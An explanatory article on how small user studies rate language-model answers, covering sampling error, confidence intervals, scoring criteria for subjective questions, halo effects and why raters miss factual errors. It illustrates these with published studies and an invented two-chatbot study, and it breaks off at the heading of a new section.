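# Small user studies of subjective answers from language models

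## How a small study of model answers works

In a user study of model answers, people read answers written by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and judge how good they are. Researchers run these studies to compare two systems, to check whether a change has improved a system, or to see whether a system's answers suit a particular group, such as patients. Most of the studies are small. A few dozen people, often members of the public who do paid tasks online, each spend up to an hour judging some of the answers, and the researchers average the results.

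### Why researchers ask people

Many questions have one correct answer and need no human judge. Researchers can put them in a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with an answer key, and have a program mark the responses. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people judged model answers about health. They say that benchmarks allow objective comparison, but that matching a predefined answer doesn't show whether the advice fits the patient's situation or whether anyone could act on it.

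An answer key works for a question like what year the Berlin Wall fell, which has one correct answer. Nobody can write a key for how to tell one's parents about dropping out of university, because several quite different answers would be acceptable.

Longer texts are harder to evaluate because they usually have no reference answer and automatic scores work poorly on them. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examines how authors at the main computational linguistics conferences evaluate longer generated texts, which about half of the 2025 papers dealt with.

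Researchers can also use a second language model as the judge. Mei and colleagues found signs that this practice is growing while human evaluation becomes less common. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared a model judge with human readers on 200 short stories, half by human authors and half by language models. The human readers gave the two halves nearly the same marks for creativity, 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The model judge, an older open model called Llama 3.3, gave every machine-written story a perfect 5. A stronger model might do better, but any model judge still has to be checked against human readers.

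### From questions to averages

Researchers begin by choosing questions. For *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) wanted questions that people ask when a partner uses phones, trackers or shared accounts to monitor or harass them. They gathered 1,183 candidates from research papers, Reddit and Quora, and kept the 385 that met their criteria. They then selected 193 of these by stratified sampling, which means dividing the pool into groups and drawing from each, so that the sample included every type of abuse and every technical means on their list.

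An easier way is to have a model write the questions. In *Curiosity by Design*, Darji and Lutellier (2025) tested a coding assistant that asks the user to clarify vague requests. They generated the vague requests with GPT-4o-mini and checked them by hand. A model can write as many questions as researchers want, but the questions resemble real requests only as far as the model can imitate real users. Whatever the source, researchers usually sort the questions into question types, such as factual questions and requests for advice, and analyse each type as a group.

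Each system then answers every question, usually once, and the researchers save the answers so that everyone judges the same text. An item is one question together with the answer or answers shown for it. Some researchers do not use fixed items. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes a project in which participants picked their own topic and chatted with two anonymised models at once, sending each message to both. This is closer to ordinary use, but hardly any two participants judge the same text, so the researchers cannot measure whether people agree about it.

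Researchers hide which system wrote each answer before showing it to raters, because a famous name may influence the rating. Tutone and colleagues removed all authorship labels from their stories. *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight styles of AI advice and showed each under a picture of an animal and a number. A rater who uses one of the systems every day may still recognise its style.

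An answer's position also affects raters' choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes a 1977 experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody gave position as a reason. Researchers therefore randomize which system's answer appears on the left, separately for each rater and item. Raters who favor the answer on the right will still do so, but this will help each system about equally often.

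Next, people called raters score or compare the answers. All the raters in one study form the panel. Raters can be experts or laypeople, and Prakash and colleagues used both. Two researchers assessed the answers for accuracy and completeness, among other things, and 114 people who had lived through such abuse reported whether they could act on the answers.

Raters judge answers in two main ways. They may score each answer, often from 1 to 5, on one or more criteria, which are named qualities scored separately. Yang and colleagues sorted the criteria in the health studies into six: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. Defining accuracy is a separate problem when a question has no settled answer. Raters may instead cast a preference vote, choosing the better of two answers to the same question. Some studies combine the two methods. For example, Darji and Lutellier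 showed two answers side by side with a scale on which 1 meant a strong preference for the ordinary assistant, 3 meant no difference, and 5 meant a strong preference for their own assistant.

Small decisions about how to count judgments change the final figures. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, collected 972 preference judgments and kept 821 after a quality filter. Of those, 148 were ties. Researchers have to decide whether to count a tie as half a vote for each side or leave it out.

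The researchers then summarise the judgements, usually for each system and question type, by calculating the share of preference votes or the mean score. In Darji and Lutellier's test of finished coding answers, ten raters judged five items each and favoured the new assistant for precision and focus in 41 of the 50 cases (82%). Ten other raters and 50 other items would have given a somewhat different percentage, and the next step is to work out how different.

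### Standard error and confidence interval

Toss a fair coin 100 times and it will seldom land heads exactly 50 times. Repeat the 100 tosses again and again, and the share of heads scatters around 50%. The standard error measures the width of that scatter. Roughly, it is the typical distance between the share in one sample and the true share. For a true share p and n independent tosses, the formula is

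standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.5 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.05, or five percentage points. About 95 in 100 such runs give between 40 and 60 heads, which is within two standard errors (more precisely, 1.96) of the true value.

In a real study nobody knows the true share, so it has to be estimated from the results. Suppose an unfamiliar coin gives 56 heads in 100 tosses. The standard error, now estimated from the observed 56%, is again about five points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 46% to 66%. If many people tossed coins and calculated intervals this way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true share. Since this interval includes 50%, the coin may well be fair. Four times as many tosses would make the interval half as wide, so 56% heads in 400 tosses would give an interval from 51% to 61%, and a fair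 coin would look doubtful.

A preference vote between two systems can be treated like a coin toss, with "A wins" in place of heads, and the same arithmetic works for any yes-or-no result. For example, Wu tested whether people notice when a page presents the answer they rejected as the one they chose. They missed 91.0% of 200 such swaps, with a 95% confidence interval from 86.2% to 94.2%. The interval extends further below 91.0% than above it because it is a Wilson interval, which uses a variant of the formula suited to shares close to 0% or 100%. Very few of the papers that Mei and colleagues examined reported any measure of statistical confidence, so readers often have to calculate it themselves.

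### An invented study

Suppose that researchers want to compare two chatbots, system A and system B. They choose 90 questions of three types:

- 30 factual questions, such as why bread goes stale faster in the fridge
- 30 advice questions, such as how to get a landlord to repair the heating
- 30 contested questions, such as whether cities should ban private cars from their centres

Each system answers all 90 questions once. That makes 180 answers and, because each question appears with both of its answers, 90 items.

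Each of the panel's 60 participants compares 15 pairs of answers, five for each of the three question types, without knowing which system wrote which, and votes for the answer they prefer in each pair. This gives 900 votes, or 300 per question type. Each type has 30 questions, so every question receives 10 votes, and each participant sees a sixth of the questions.

If the two systems were equally good and every vote were an independent toss of a fair coin, the formula above would give these figures:

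| Votes counted together | Number of votes | Standard error | Range for 95% of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 10 | 15.8 points | 19% to 81% |
| One question type | 300 | 2.9 points | 44% to 56% |
| All questions | 900 | 1.7 points | 47% to 53% |

Ten votes on a single question give very little evidence of which system's answer people prefer. Even 300 votes can be too few. If system A won 55% of 300 votes on advice questions, the 95% confidence interval would run from 49% to 61%, so the researchers could not rule out a tie. Intervals calculated this way are also too narrow, because votes by the same person or on the same question are not independent.

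### How large the studies are

Sixty participants and 90 items are ordinary numbers for this kind of work. Darji and Lutellier had 10 participants and 100 items in the first of their two studies. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (Bao, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) had 30 participants and 10 items, Wu had 50 participants and 300 items, and Sabouri and colleagues had 98 participants and 40 items. Expert panels tend to be much smaller, and generally had five members or fewer in the health studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed. Among larger studies, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* had at least 1,848 comparisons in each of 22 demographic groups.

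Sample sizes depend a good deal on custom. Caine (2016), in *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, reviewed every paper from the 2014 edition of CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. The most common sample size was 12 participants, used in a tenth of the studies that reported one. The median was 18, and 70% of the studies had fewer than 30. A "local standard" is the sample size that researchers in a field expect, based on earlier publications of the same kind.

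The figure of 12 is probably the wrong one to borrow for studies of model answers. Most of the studies in Caine's count took place in person, with a median of 15 participants, while the remote ones had a median of 77. The invented study uses an online panel and has slightly fewer than 77 participants.

Caine also warns against choosing a sample size only because it is customary, since a number that many others have used may not be right for a new question. She does not accept that there is a threshold below which a sample is too small. Each additional participant adds something, but less as the sample grows. For studies that end in a statistical test, she recommends calculating beforehand how many participants are needed to detect the expected difference.

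### People, questions and model outputs

Such a study samples more than just people, though readers tend to look first at the number of participants. The 60 people on the invented panel stand in for everyone who might use system A or system B. Another 60 would have voted somewhat differently, and a panel of pensioners or programmers might have voted very differently.

The questions are also a sample. A study might use thirty requests for advice to represent all the advice people seek from a chatbot. If a third of them happen to be about landlords, a system that is good at answering tenancy law questions will seem better at giving advice in general than it is.

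Of the samples in a study, the model's outputs are the easiest to overlook. A language model normally picks its words partly by chance, so it can answer the same question differently the next time. Tutone and colleagues produced their machine-written stories at the vendors' default settings, and they list as a limitation that they did not explore how other settings would have changed the texts. In the invented study, system A answers each question once, and all ten raters of that question read the same text. If the answer is clumsy, all ten will mark it down without knowing whether a second try would have been better.

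## Accuracy, completeness and clarity when a question has no single right answer

Suppose the researchers in the invented study also want to know why people prefer one system. They ask every rater to score both answers in each pair from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. With 15 pairs, two answers per pair and three criteria, that adds 90 scores per rater, or 5,400 in all. Accuracy has an obvious meaning when the question is why bread goes stale faster in the fridge, but if the question is whether cities should ban private cars from their centres, raters have to decide for themselves what accuracy means, and they may decide differently.

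### Five kinds of question

Anyone can look up the answer to a question of settled fact. For example, bread goes stale faster in the fridge because its starch recrystallises faster in the cold, so it is wrong to attribute the staling to mould.

Other questions call for expert judgement, such as whether a crack above a door means that a house is subsiding. This question has a true answer, but estimating it takes training, and two competent surveyors may disagree until someone digs down to inspect the foundations.

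Good advice depends on the asker's situation. A tenant with a written contract and some savings can press a landlord about the heating in ways that would be risky for someone who rents a room informally.

Some questions involve contested values. People who agree on all the facts about traffic can still disagree about banning cars because they weigh clean air, trade and access differently. Answers to questions of taste, such as whether Matisse was a better painter than Picasso, depend on what a person likes.

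The three criteria mean something different for each kind:

| Kind of question | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | The statements are true | Nothing is missing that would change the answer | A reader can repeat the answer correctly | Anyone with a reference work; readers for clarity |
| Expert judgement | Competent experts would defend the answer and its degree of confidence | It names the main alternatives and what would decide between them | A layperson knows what to do next | Several experts; laypeople for clarity |
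| Advice | The facts are true and apply to the asker's situation | It covers the options open to this person, with their risks | The asker could act on it | An expert for the facts; the asker for the fit |
| Contested values | The facts are true, and each position appears as its holders would put it | No major position or consideration is missing | A reader can tell the facts from the opinions | A fact-checker; people who hold each position |
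| Taste | Facts about the works are true; the verdict is neither accurate nor inaccurate | It gives enough description for readers to form their own view | A reader can follow the reasons for the verdict | A reference work for the facts; nobody for the verdict |

Lay raters are better placed to judge clarity than accuracy or completeness, provided they resemble the intended readers. An expert may rate a muddled explanation as clear because she fills in the gaps without noticing. Completeness is harder to judge. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) defines it as covering the key aspects of a request without major omissions, so someone first has to decide which aspects are key. Raters who do not know the subject will miss omissions. A more complete answer is also often longer and less clear.

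Some researchers combine the criteria. The rating form in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has one score for correctness and completeness and another for coherence and clarity. A low score on the first could mean that an answer is false or that it is too short, though raters can also tick boxes for incorrect or missing information. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which deals with open-ended requests, uses a single scale whose top mark requires relevant, accurate and comprehensive information. One response in its rating materials is the pun "I'm feline good about this!", which is hard to judge for accuracy or comprehensiveness.

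### Checkable parts of a subjective answer

Most answers to subjective questions contain several kinds of statements. Suppose system A answers the question about cars by saying that it recommends a ban because a city of similar size halved its traffic deaths after introducing one. It adds that opponents of such bans mostly care about convenience, and it suggests that the asker take the tram.

When a model answers a question about whether to ban cars, a fact-checker can look up the traffic deaths it cites. People who oppose the ban can judge whether the answer reports their reasons fairly, and a disabled driver would probably object that access matters more to her than convenience. If the asker mentioned living in a village without public transport, anyone can see that the advice about the tram does not fit. But the recommendation itself depends on how much weight to give road deaths and access,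 and no record or expert can show that a rater who weighs them differently is mistaken.

Researchers can separate the opinions in an answer from its factual statements and advice. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) studied how varied the opinions of language models are, using 100 real user questions that allow several reasonable positions. A model split each answer into single statements and kept only judgements that others could agree or disagree with, discarding factual statements and practical advice. People checked 398 of the extractions and accepted 98.2%, but the check did not measure how many opinions the model missed. A study of accuracy could use the same procedure and keep the factual statements instead.

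If two systems each answer 30 contested questions, and each answer contains eight factual statements, checking all 480 statements at five minutes each takes 40 hours. An answer can pass this check and still mislead through a one-sided choice of facts. Checking for fairness also requires a list of positions that a fair answer must mention, and people disagree about which positions belong on it.

### Disagreement without a mistake

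In *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), the philosopher Max Kölbel gives a definition that fits the part of an answer nobody can check. In a faultless disagreement, one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the opposite. Both know the paintings well, and it seems that neither would improve her views by changing her mind. When two people disagree about how many people are in a room, by contrast, at least one of them has made a mistake.

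Kölbel thinks that in some disputes about taste, someone is mistaken. A person may rank one film star's looks above another's because he has forgotten what the other looked like, and he would correct himself if he saw a photograph. A rater who favours the car ban only because she believed a false figure about traffic deaths has made a similar mistake.

There is a short argument that faultless disagreement is impossible. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he is not, Olivia does. Either way, one of them believes something untrue, which is a mistake.

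Realists accept this conclusion and say that either Olivia or Felicity is wrong, though perhaps nobody can find out which. Some add that both may have reasoned well. Kölbel finds that puzzling, because a person could then have all the evidence, use it flawlessly and still arrive at a false belief. Other philosophers reply that the two women do not disagree, since each only reports her own preference. Kölbel objects that people distinguish between an opinion and a preference. If Olivia changes her mind on Wednesday, she can say that her opinion on Monday was false, even though she did prefer Matisse then.

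Kölbel holds that propositions are true or false relative to a perspective, and that people are mistaken only if they believe something untrue from their own perspective. Two people who disagree about whether sardines are tasty can both be correct, but two people who disagree about the number of chairs in a room cannot.

A divided vote means different things under these theories. Suppose ten raters judge the answers only by their recommendations, and six prefer the one that supports the ban. If there is a true answer, some of the ten are wrong, and the majority might be weak evidence of the truth. If the votes only report preferences, all ten can be right, and the result describes these ten people. The researchers do not need to choose between the theories, because none of them can be used to determine which answer is correct.

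It is less clear that values work like taste. Kölbel lists moral value among the candidates for faultless disagreement but takes most of his examples from taste, where he thinks the intuition is strongest. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that moral questions can have true answers and that people can still disagree about them without fault, if "fault" refers to how they formed their beliefs. A contested question might then have a right answer that no panel can check.

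### One standard or each rater's own view

Researchers have to tell raters what to do when their opinions differ. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive instructions, which set out one standard for raters to apply regardless of their own views, from descriptive instructions, which ask raters for those views.

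Röttger and colleagues compared descriptive and prescriptive instructions by having 60 people, in three groups of 20, label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They chose posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, so disagreement was likely. They asked the descriptive group, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" They asked the prescriptive group whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and gave them detailed guidelines. A control group answered the same question with only a short definition.

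| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 meaning perfect agreement. People who received the short definition agreed with each other as little as people who gave their own opinion, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them.

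Studies of model answers often define a criterion in only a sentence or two. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), for example, defines clarity on a scale from 0 for a vague or confusing response to 5 for a straightforward and unambiguous one. Raters with so little guidance will probably apply their own idea of clarity, though a single experiment on hate speech is not enough to prove it.

Detailed guidelines make raters consistent, but not necessarily right. If the researchers write that an accurate answer to a contested question gives both sides equal space, raters will agree more, but every accuracy score will reflect the researchers' opinion about balance. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in writing that opinion down, because others can then challenge it. They also point out that guidelines never cover every case, so raters still have to use some personal judgement.

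Descriptive instructions have a different drawback. Researchers need dozens or even hundreds of raters per item to represent the range of opinion in a population, and the invented study has only ten. When two of them disagree, the scores don't show whether they hold different views or one of them was careless.

A study can ask raters both to apply a fixed rule and to give their own opinion, as long as it asks for each separately. Raters of an answer about the car ban could first mark yes or no for whether it mentions people who cannot walk far, then say how convincing they personally find it. If they are told only to "rate the accuracy of this answer", some will check the facts and others will report whether they agree, so the average of their scores will have no clear meaning.

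### Whether three scores are three measurements

Good definitions do not guarantee separate measurements. A rater who likes an answer may give it high marks for everything. Psychologists call this the halo effect: an overall impression colours the scores on separate criteria. They have discussed it since Edward Thorndike described it in 1920. In a simple model,

score on a criterion = quality on that criterion + h × overall impression + chance.

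If h is zero, there is no halo. The larger h is, the more a score for clarity also reflects whatever else the rater liked or disliked.

Researchers often look at the correlation between criteria, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 1 when two scores rise and fall in perfect step. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), which covers 776 conversations with models that handle audio, found a correlation of 0.79 between response quality and task completion. Correlated scores contain less separate information than their number suggests. If three scores have the same spread and each pair correlates at r, their average varies as much as the average of

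3 / (1 + 2r)

unrelated scores. With r = 0 that is three scores, with r = 0.5 it is 1.5, and with r = 0.79 it is about 1.2.

Scores on different criteria can correlate highly without a halo, because an answer that is good in one way is often good in others. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, examined how language models and trained people score student essays. The people's scores for different traits of the same essay correlated at 0.54 to 0.74. Sunkavalli attributes most of such correlation to real ability, since students who organise an essay well tend to write good sentences too. Researchers can use a statistical model to remove each essay's general level and examine what remains, but the result depends on the details of the analysis. For the same human raters, the remaining correlation was 0.00 to 0.26 in one analysis and 0.36 to 0.59 in another. To measure h, researchers need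 to change the overall impression while keeping the quality on one criterion the same.

### The distractor test

For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected answers from four language models, together with reference texts. The tasks were to summarise news articles, describe products and explain how to do things. Paid online raters saw two answers at a time. One group marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error, including factual errors, contradictions, repetition and refusal to answer. A different group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The study covered 900 answers and 4,440 annotations.

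Some pairs included a distractor, an answer the same model had written for a different task. Raters gave the distractor the lower score more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. The distractor deserved a low mark for relevance, but raters marked it down for inaccuracy and self-contradiction, even though moving an answer to another question causes neither. They did not mark it down for repetition or refusal, which are easier to see.

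The raters may have treated a description of the wrong product as false, which in a sense it is. Hosking and colleagues had told them to judge factual accuracy in absolute terms, but people in a hurry may not have done so. In that case the raters misunderstood the criterion and there was no halo, but their scores for factual accuracy would still partly measure relevance.

Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. They used Lasso regression, which gives each kind of error a weight and sets negligible weights to zero. Refusal had the largest weight, while factual errors and inconsistency with the source material had much smaller ones. Four kinds of error had a weight of zero, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of answers, which is too few to tell whether raters care about them.

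People may mind false statements more than the regression suggests. Raters agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on the AC1 agreement coefficient), and measurement error usually reduces a variable's weight in a regression. The people who gave the overall scores may also have missed many of the false statements.

### Confident wording and length

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively, and in simple or complex language. This produced 1,500 answers. Separate groups of raters judged the answers' overall quality, errors, assertiveness and complexity. The three researchers also checked 300 examples for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates.

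The paid raters reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. The raters reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers concede that they were not strictly unbiased.

Overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. The correlation alone does not show that confident wording raises scores, because better answers may also sound more confident. The hidden instructions are better evidence. Answers written to sound authoritative received slightly higher quality scores, and cautious answers received the lowest. But the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters had good reason to dislike refusals.

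Today's models make fewer and different errors, so the error rates from 2023 are out of date. Human raters' habits have probably changed less. How often people catch errors in realistic tasks is a separate question.

Length can also affect how factual an answer seems. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 participants rated 29,347 answers. After each conversation, participants scored the answer they had liked best on seven qualities. They rated longer answers as more factual, but the association was small, and longer answers may really contain more facts. The density of numbers and names, a rough sign of how much information an answer contains, had almost no relation to how factual it seemed.

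Chen and colleagues also found that the seven scores contained some separate information and did not just repeat one overall impression. Participants who said they cared especially about a particular quality, such as creativity, gave relatively higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong on that quality. This relation disappeared when Chen and colleagues deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality. They needed averages over hundreds of people to detect the separate information, so a panel of 60 would probably miss it.

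Trained raters with a narrow task can be better at scoring these qualities separately. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had models explain in one sentence what a speaker in an interview meant. Four trained raters scored 60 of these sentences, three raters for each, on accuracy (how well the sentence captured the speaker's intention), nuance and coherence. Llama 4 Scout shared the lowest average for accuracy, 3.25 out of 5, but had the highest for coherence, 4.86. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.61 for accuracy but had the lowest coherence score, 4.06, and often broke off in mid-sentence. These averages are rough, with only 12 sentences per model, but the raters evidently did not give each model the same score for every quality.

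### Three evaluators in Aveiro

Scores alone seldom show what a rater was thinking, so Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked for written explanations in *Plausibility as Failure*. Three evaluators at the University of Aveiro in Portugal judged 92 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat, in three rounds of 10, 7 and 6 questions. In the first two rounds, they scored the answers from 1 to 5. In the third, they answered yes-or-no questions about errors and described what they had found.

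Evaluators often explained their scores using a different criterion from the one they were scoring. In the first round, evaluators who were scoring correctness wrote about depth, bias or consistency. One evaluator complained that the chatbot named only one public health problem that had marred the 2024 Olympics, although the question asked for only one. Some evaluators gave good scores but negative comments. Evaluators also tended to be more satisfied with long answers and long lists of references, even when the references were poor.

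Another question was a request for help planning a train journey. The three evaluators disagreed about the relevance of one chatbot's answer. One gave it the lowest mark because it contained no actual timetable. Another gave it a middling mark, noting that it lacked the timetable and the cost of travel. The third gave it the highest mark without comment.

Comments from three people can show that such confusion happens and what it looks like, but not how common it is. The three evaluators were colleagues of the researchers who interpreted their comments, and all worked in communication technologies and sciences. Members of the public might confuse the criteria more often, or differently. The evaluation form may have contributed to the confusion, since it listed entailment, correctness, consistency, agreement and depth as separate criteria, and the evaluators reported that the work overwhelmed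 them.

The study also provides little evidence about change over time, because Oliveira and colleagues changed the questions and the form between rounds. A difference between the first and third rounds could come from either change, or from practice or fatigue.

### Remedies and their limits

Researchers can describe what particular scores mean. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* describes points 1, 4, 7 and 10 on its ten-point scales. For following instructions, a 7 means the answer mostly does what the user asked but misses some details. Raters can still disagree about "mostly" and "some", so it helps to show them real answers that deserve a 4 and a 7. Each question type needs its own examples. For contested questions, an accuracy score of 2 out of 5 could mean the answer gives a false central number or attributes to one side a reason it does not hold.

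Raters still disagree when a scale describes what its scores mean. Han and colleagues gave their trained raters descriptions of low and high scores, but the reliability of a single rater was only 0.49 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect. The average of three raters reached 0.74 to 0.78. Descriptions also do not make the step from 2 to 3 equal to the step from 4 to 5, which matters when researchers average the scores.

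Another remedy is to have different people score each criterion, so that nobody's clarity score can influence their accuracy score. Sunkavalli tried the equivalent with six inexpensive language models, having each score one trait of an essay at a time. The median remaining correlation between traits fell from 0.31 to 0.16, though people may not respond the same way.

If each rater scored only one criterion, the invented study would have three groups of 20 raters, and each answer would receive about three scores per criterion instead of ten. The halo effect would remain, because a rater who scores only accuracy still sees the layout and the confident tone. In the distractor test, the people who marked errors gave no overall scores, but irrelevance still affected their judgement of the facts.

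Researchers can also include a few distractors of their own. Suppose an answer about stale bread averages 4.2 for clarity under its own question and 3.4 when other raters see it under the question about the landlord. The text is the same, so the raters' clarity scores also depend on relevance. This test works less well for completeness, which should change with the question. Distractors are also extreme cases, so a large effect with them doesn't show how much halo there is between two reasonable answers.

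Finally, researchers can report the correlations between criteria, which requires no data beyond the scores. They should calculate them across individual answers, not system averages. In *Putting HUMANS first*, the scores for understanding and overall satisfaction correlated at 0.67 across conversations and at 0.95 across the averages of seven models. The invented study has only two systems, so a correlation across their averages would be 1 or −1 unless the systems tied on a criterion.

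## Why raters miss errors

Raters can mark down only the errors they notice. Suppose system A says that bread goes stale faster in the fridge because the cold turns its starch to sugar. That happens in potatoes, but not in bread. System B gives the correct reason, that the starch recrystallises, in a clumsier paragraph. A rater who knows no food chemistry finds both explanations plausible and picks A's because it reads better, even if she cares a great deal about accuracy.

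### A model of one vote

Take a pair in which one answer is correct and the other contains an error. The detection rate, d, is the share of such errors that raters notice. Assume that raters who notice the error always vote for the correct answer. Those who miss it vote on other grounds, such as style, and pick the correct answer with probability s. The correct answer then wins a vote with probability

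d + (1 − d)s.

If d is 0.61 and style favours neither answer, so s is 0.5, the correct answer gets about 80% of the votes. If the wrong answer is more attractive and s is only 0.2, the correct answer's share falls to 69%.

If raters notice more than half of the errors (d > 0.5), the correct answer wins a majority whatever the value of s, the share of raters missing an error who still choose the correct answer. If they notice fewer than half, the correct answer loses when s is below (0.5 − d) / (1 − d). With d = 0.3, for example, the wrong answer wins if fewer than 29% of the raters who miss the error choose the correct answer.

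Researchers cannot work out d from the votes alone. A panel with d = 0.61 and s = 0.2 would produce a result of 69%, but so would a panel with d = 0.38 and s = 0.5, which misses far more errors.

The model overestimates how reliable raters are because it leaves out two behaviors. Some people vote for an answer they know to be wrong, and some see errors in correct answers. Both reduce the correct answer's share of the vote.

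### Programmers judging ChatGPT in 2023

The detection rate of 0.61 comes from *Who Answers It Better?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), an early study that compared ChatGPT's answers with those on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kabir and colleagues first checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions themselves and judged 52% incorrect. Today's models make far fewer such mistakes, but the user study that followed still illustrates how people miss errors.

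Twelve programmers, most of them students, saw up to eight questions. Each came with ChatGPT's answer and the accepted human answer, unlabelled and in random order. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions. Participants scored both answers, chose the one they preferred and said which answer, if either, was incorrect. They could search the web and read documentation, but not use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. Each participant got through about five questions in 20 minutes, which produced 56 rated pairs in total.

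Participants preferred the human answer to ChatGPT's 65% of the time and rated it more correct, 4.41 against 3.21 out of 5. They failed to identify the incorrect answer 39% of the time. The abstract gives 39.34% as the share of votes for ChatGPT, but according to the results section, that figure is the share of missed errors and ChatGPT received 34.82% of the votes.

In interviews, seven of the 12 participants said that ChatGPT's insightful explanations and readable, comprehensive solutions had made them believe wrong answers. Six mentioned their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between self-rated expertise and missed errors, though one would be easy to miss with only 12 participants. Participants usually caught obvious errors but often missed those they could have found only by running the code or reading the documentation.

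The true detection rate may have been lower than 61%. Participants could choose the first answer, the second or neither. If those who saw no error had guessed evenly among the three, a third of them would have been right by luck, and the true rate would be only 41%. If they had all chosen "neither", it would be 61%. Participants could also compare the wrong answer with a correct one, as four said they did, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a question usually gets one answer.

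### The 77% figure

Kabir and colleagues also report that 77.27% of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred were incorrect. They don't give the counts, but 17 out of 22 would produce this percentage. The 95% confidence interval for that count runs from 57% to 90%, and it would be wider if it accounted for the same person casting several votes.

The other percentages do not fit these counts. A 34.82% preference for ChatGPT across 56 pairs would be 19.5 preferences, not 22. A figure of 39.34% requires at least 61 judgements (24 out of 61), but there were only 56 pairs. Some of the figures may be averages of each participant's own percentage, but the paper does not say so.

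Even with exact counts, 77% would mean little without a comparison. If participants had ignored correctness completely, the share of wrong answers among the ChatGPT answers they preferred would be about the same as the share among all the ChatGPT answers they saw. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, or 62.5%, but most participants didn't reach all eight. Everyone saw the questions in the same order and could skip unfamiliar topics, so the share of wrong answers among the 56 pairs could have been quite different. The table assumes 22 preferences for ChatGPT, 17 of them for wrong answers:

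| Wrong ChatGPT answers among the 56 shown | Wrong answers preferred | Correct answers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 28 (50%) | 17 of 28 (61%) | 5 of 28 (18%) |
| 35 (62.5%) | 17 of 35 (49%) | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| 43 (77%) | 17 of 43 (40%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| 49 (87.5%) | 17 of 49 (35%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |

In the first two rows, participants chose ChatGPT more often when it was wrong. In the third, correctness made almost no difference, and in the last, participants mostly avoided the wrong answers. All four rows are consistent with the published 77%.

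### Missing knowledge

Readers can spot some faults from the text alone, but they need to know the subject to spot others. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (Łajewska, Balog and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds on paid online workers. In the first experiment, 96 workers each rated answers to ten questions, and some of the answers contained planted factual errors. One question asked how to combine hiking with visits to wineries famous for Malbec. The correct answer recommended Mendoza in Argentina, and the false one recommended Penedès in Spain, where nobody produces Malbec.

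Łajewska and colleagues tried to make the errors easy to detect, yet they report that the errors had no significant effect on how factually correct workers found the answers. Workers may have noticed something, since the table of results lists a p-value of 0.014 for this effect, below the study's threshold of 0.05. However, the table doesn't label the effect as even "small". Workers who said they knew a topic well were not significantly better at noticing errors in answers about it.

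In the second experiment, 27 other workers rated answers that differed in fairness. One question asked how the Watergate scandal affected President Nixon's legacy. A balanced answer described both the damage to his reputation and its later partial recovery, while a one-sided answer described only the damage. This time the workers noticed the difference, which had small to medium effects on their ratings of diversity and balance. The second experiment collected 270 judgements and the first collected 960, so sample size does not explain why only the second found a difference.

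People who read that Nixon's legacy is nothing but disgrace can suspect that something is missing, but nothing in the text about Penedès would make them suspicious. On the question about banning cars, raters would therefore be more likely to notice that an answer ignores disabled drivers than that it gives the wrong number of traffic deaths.

### The cost of checking

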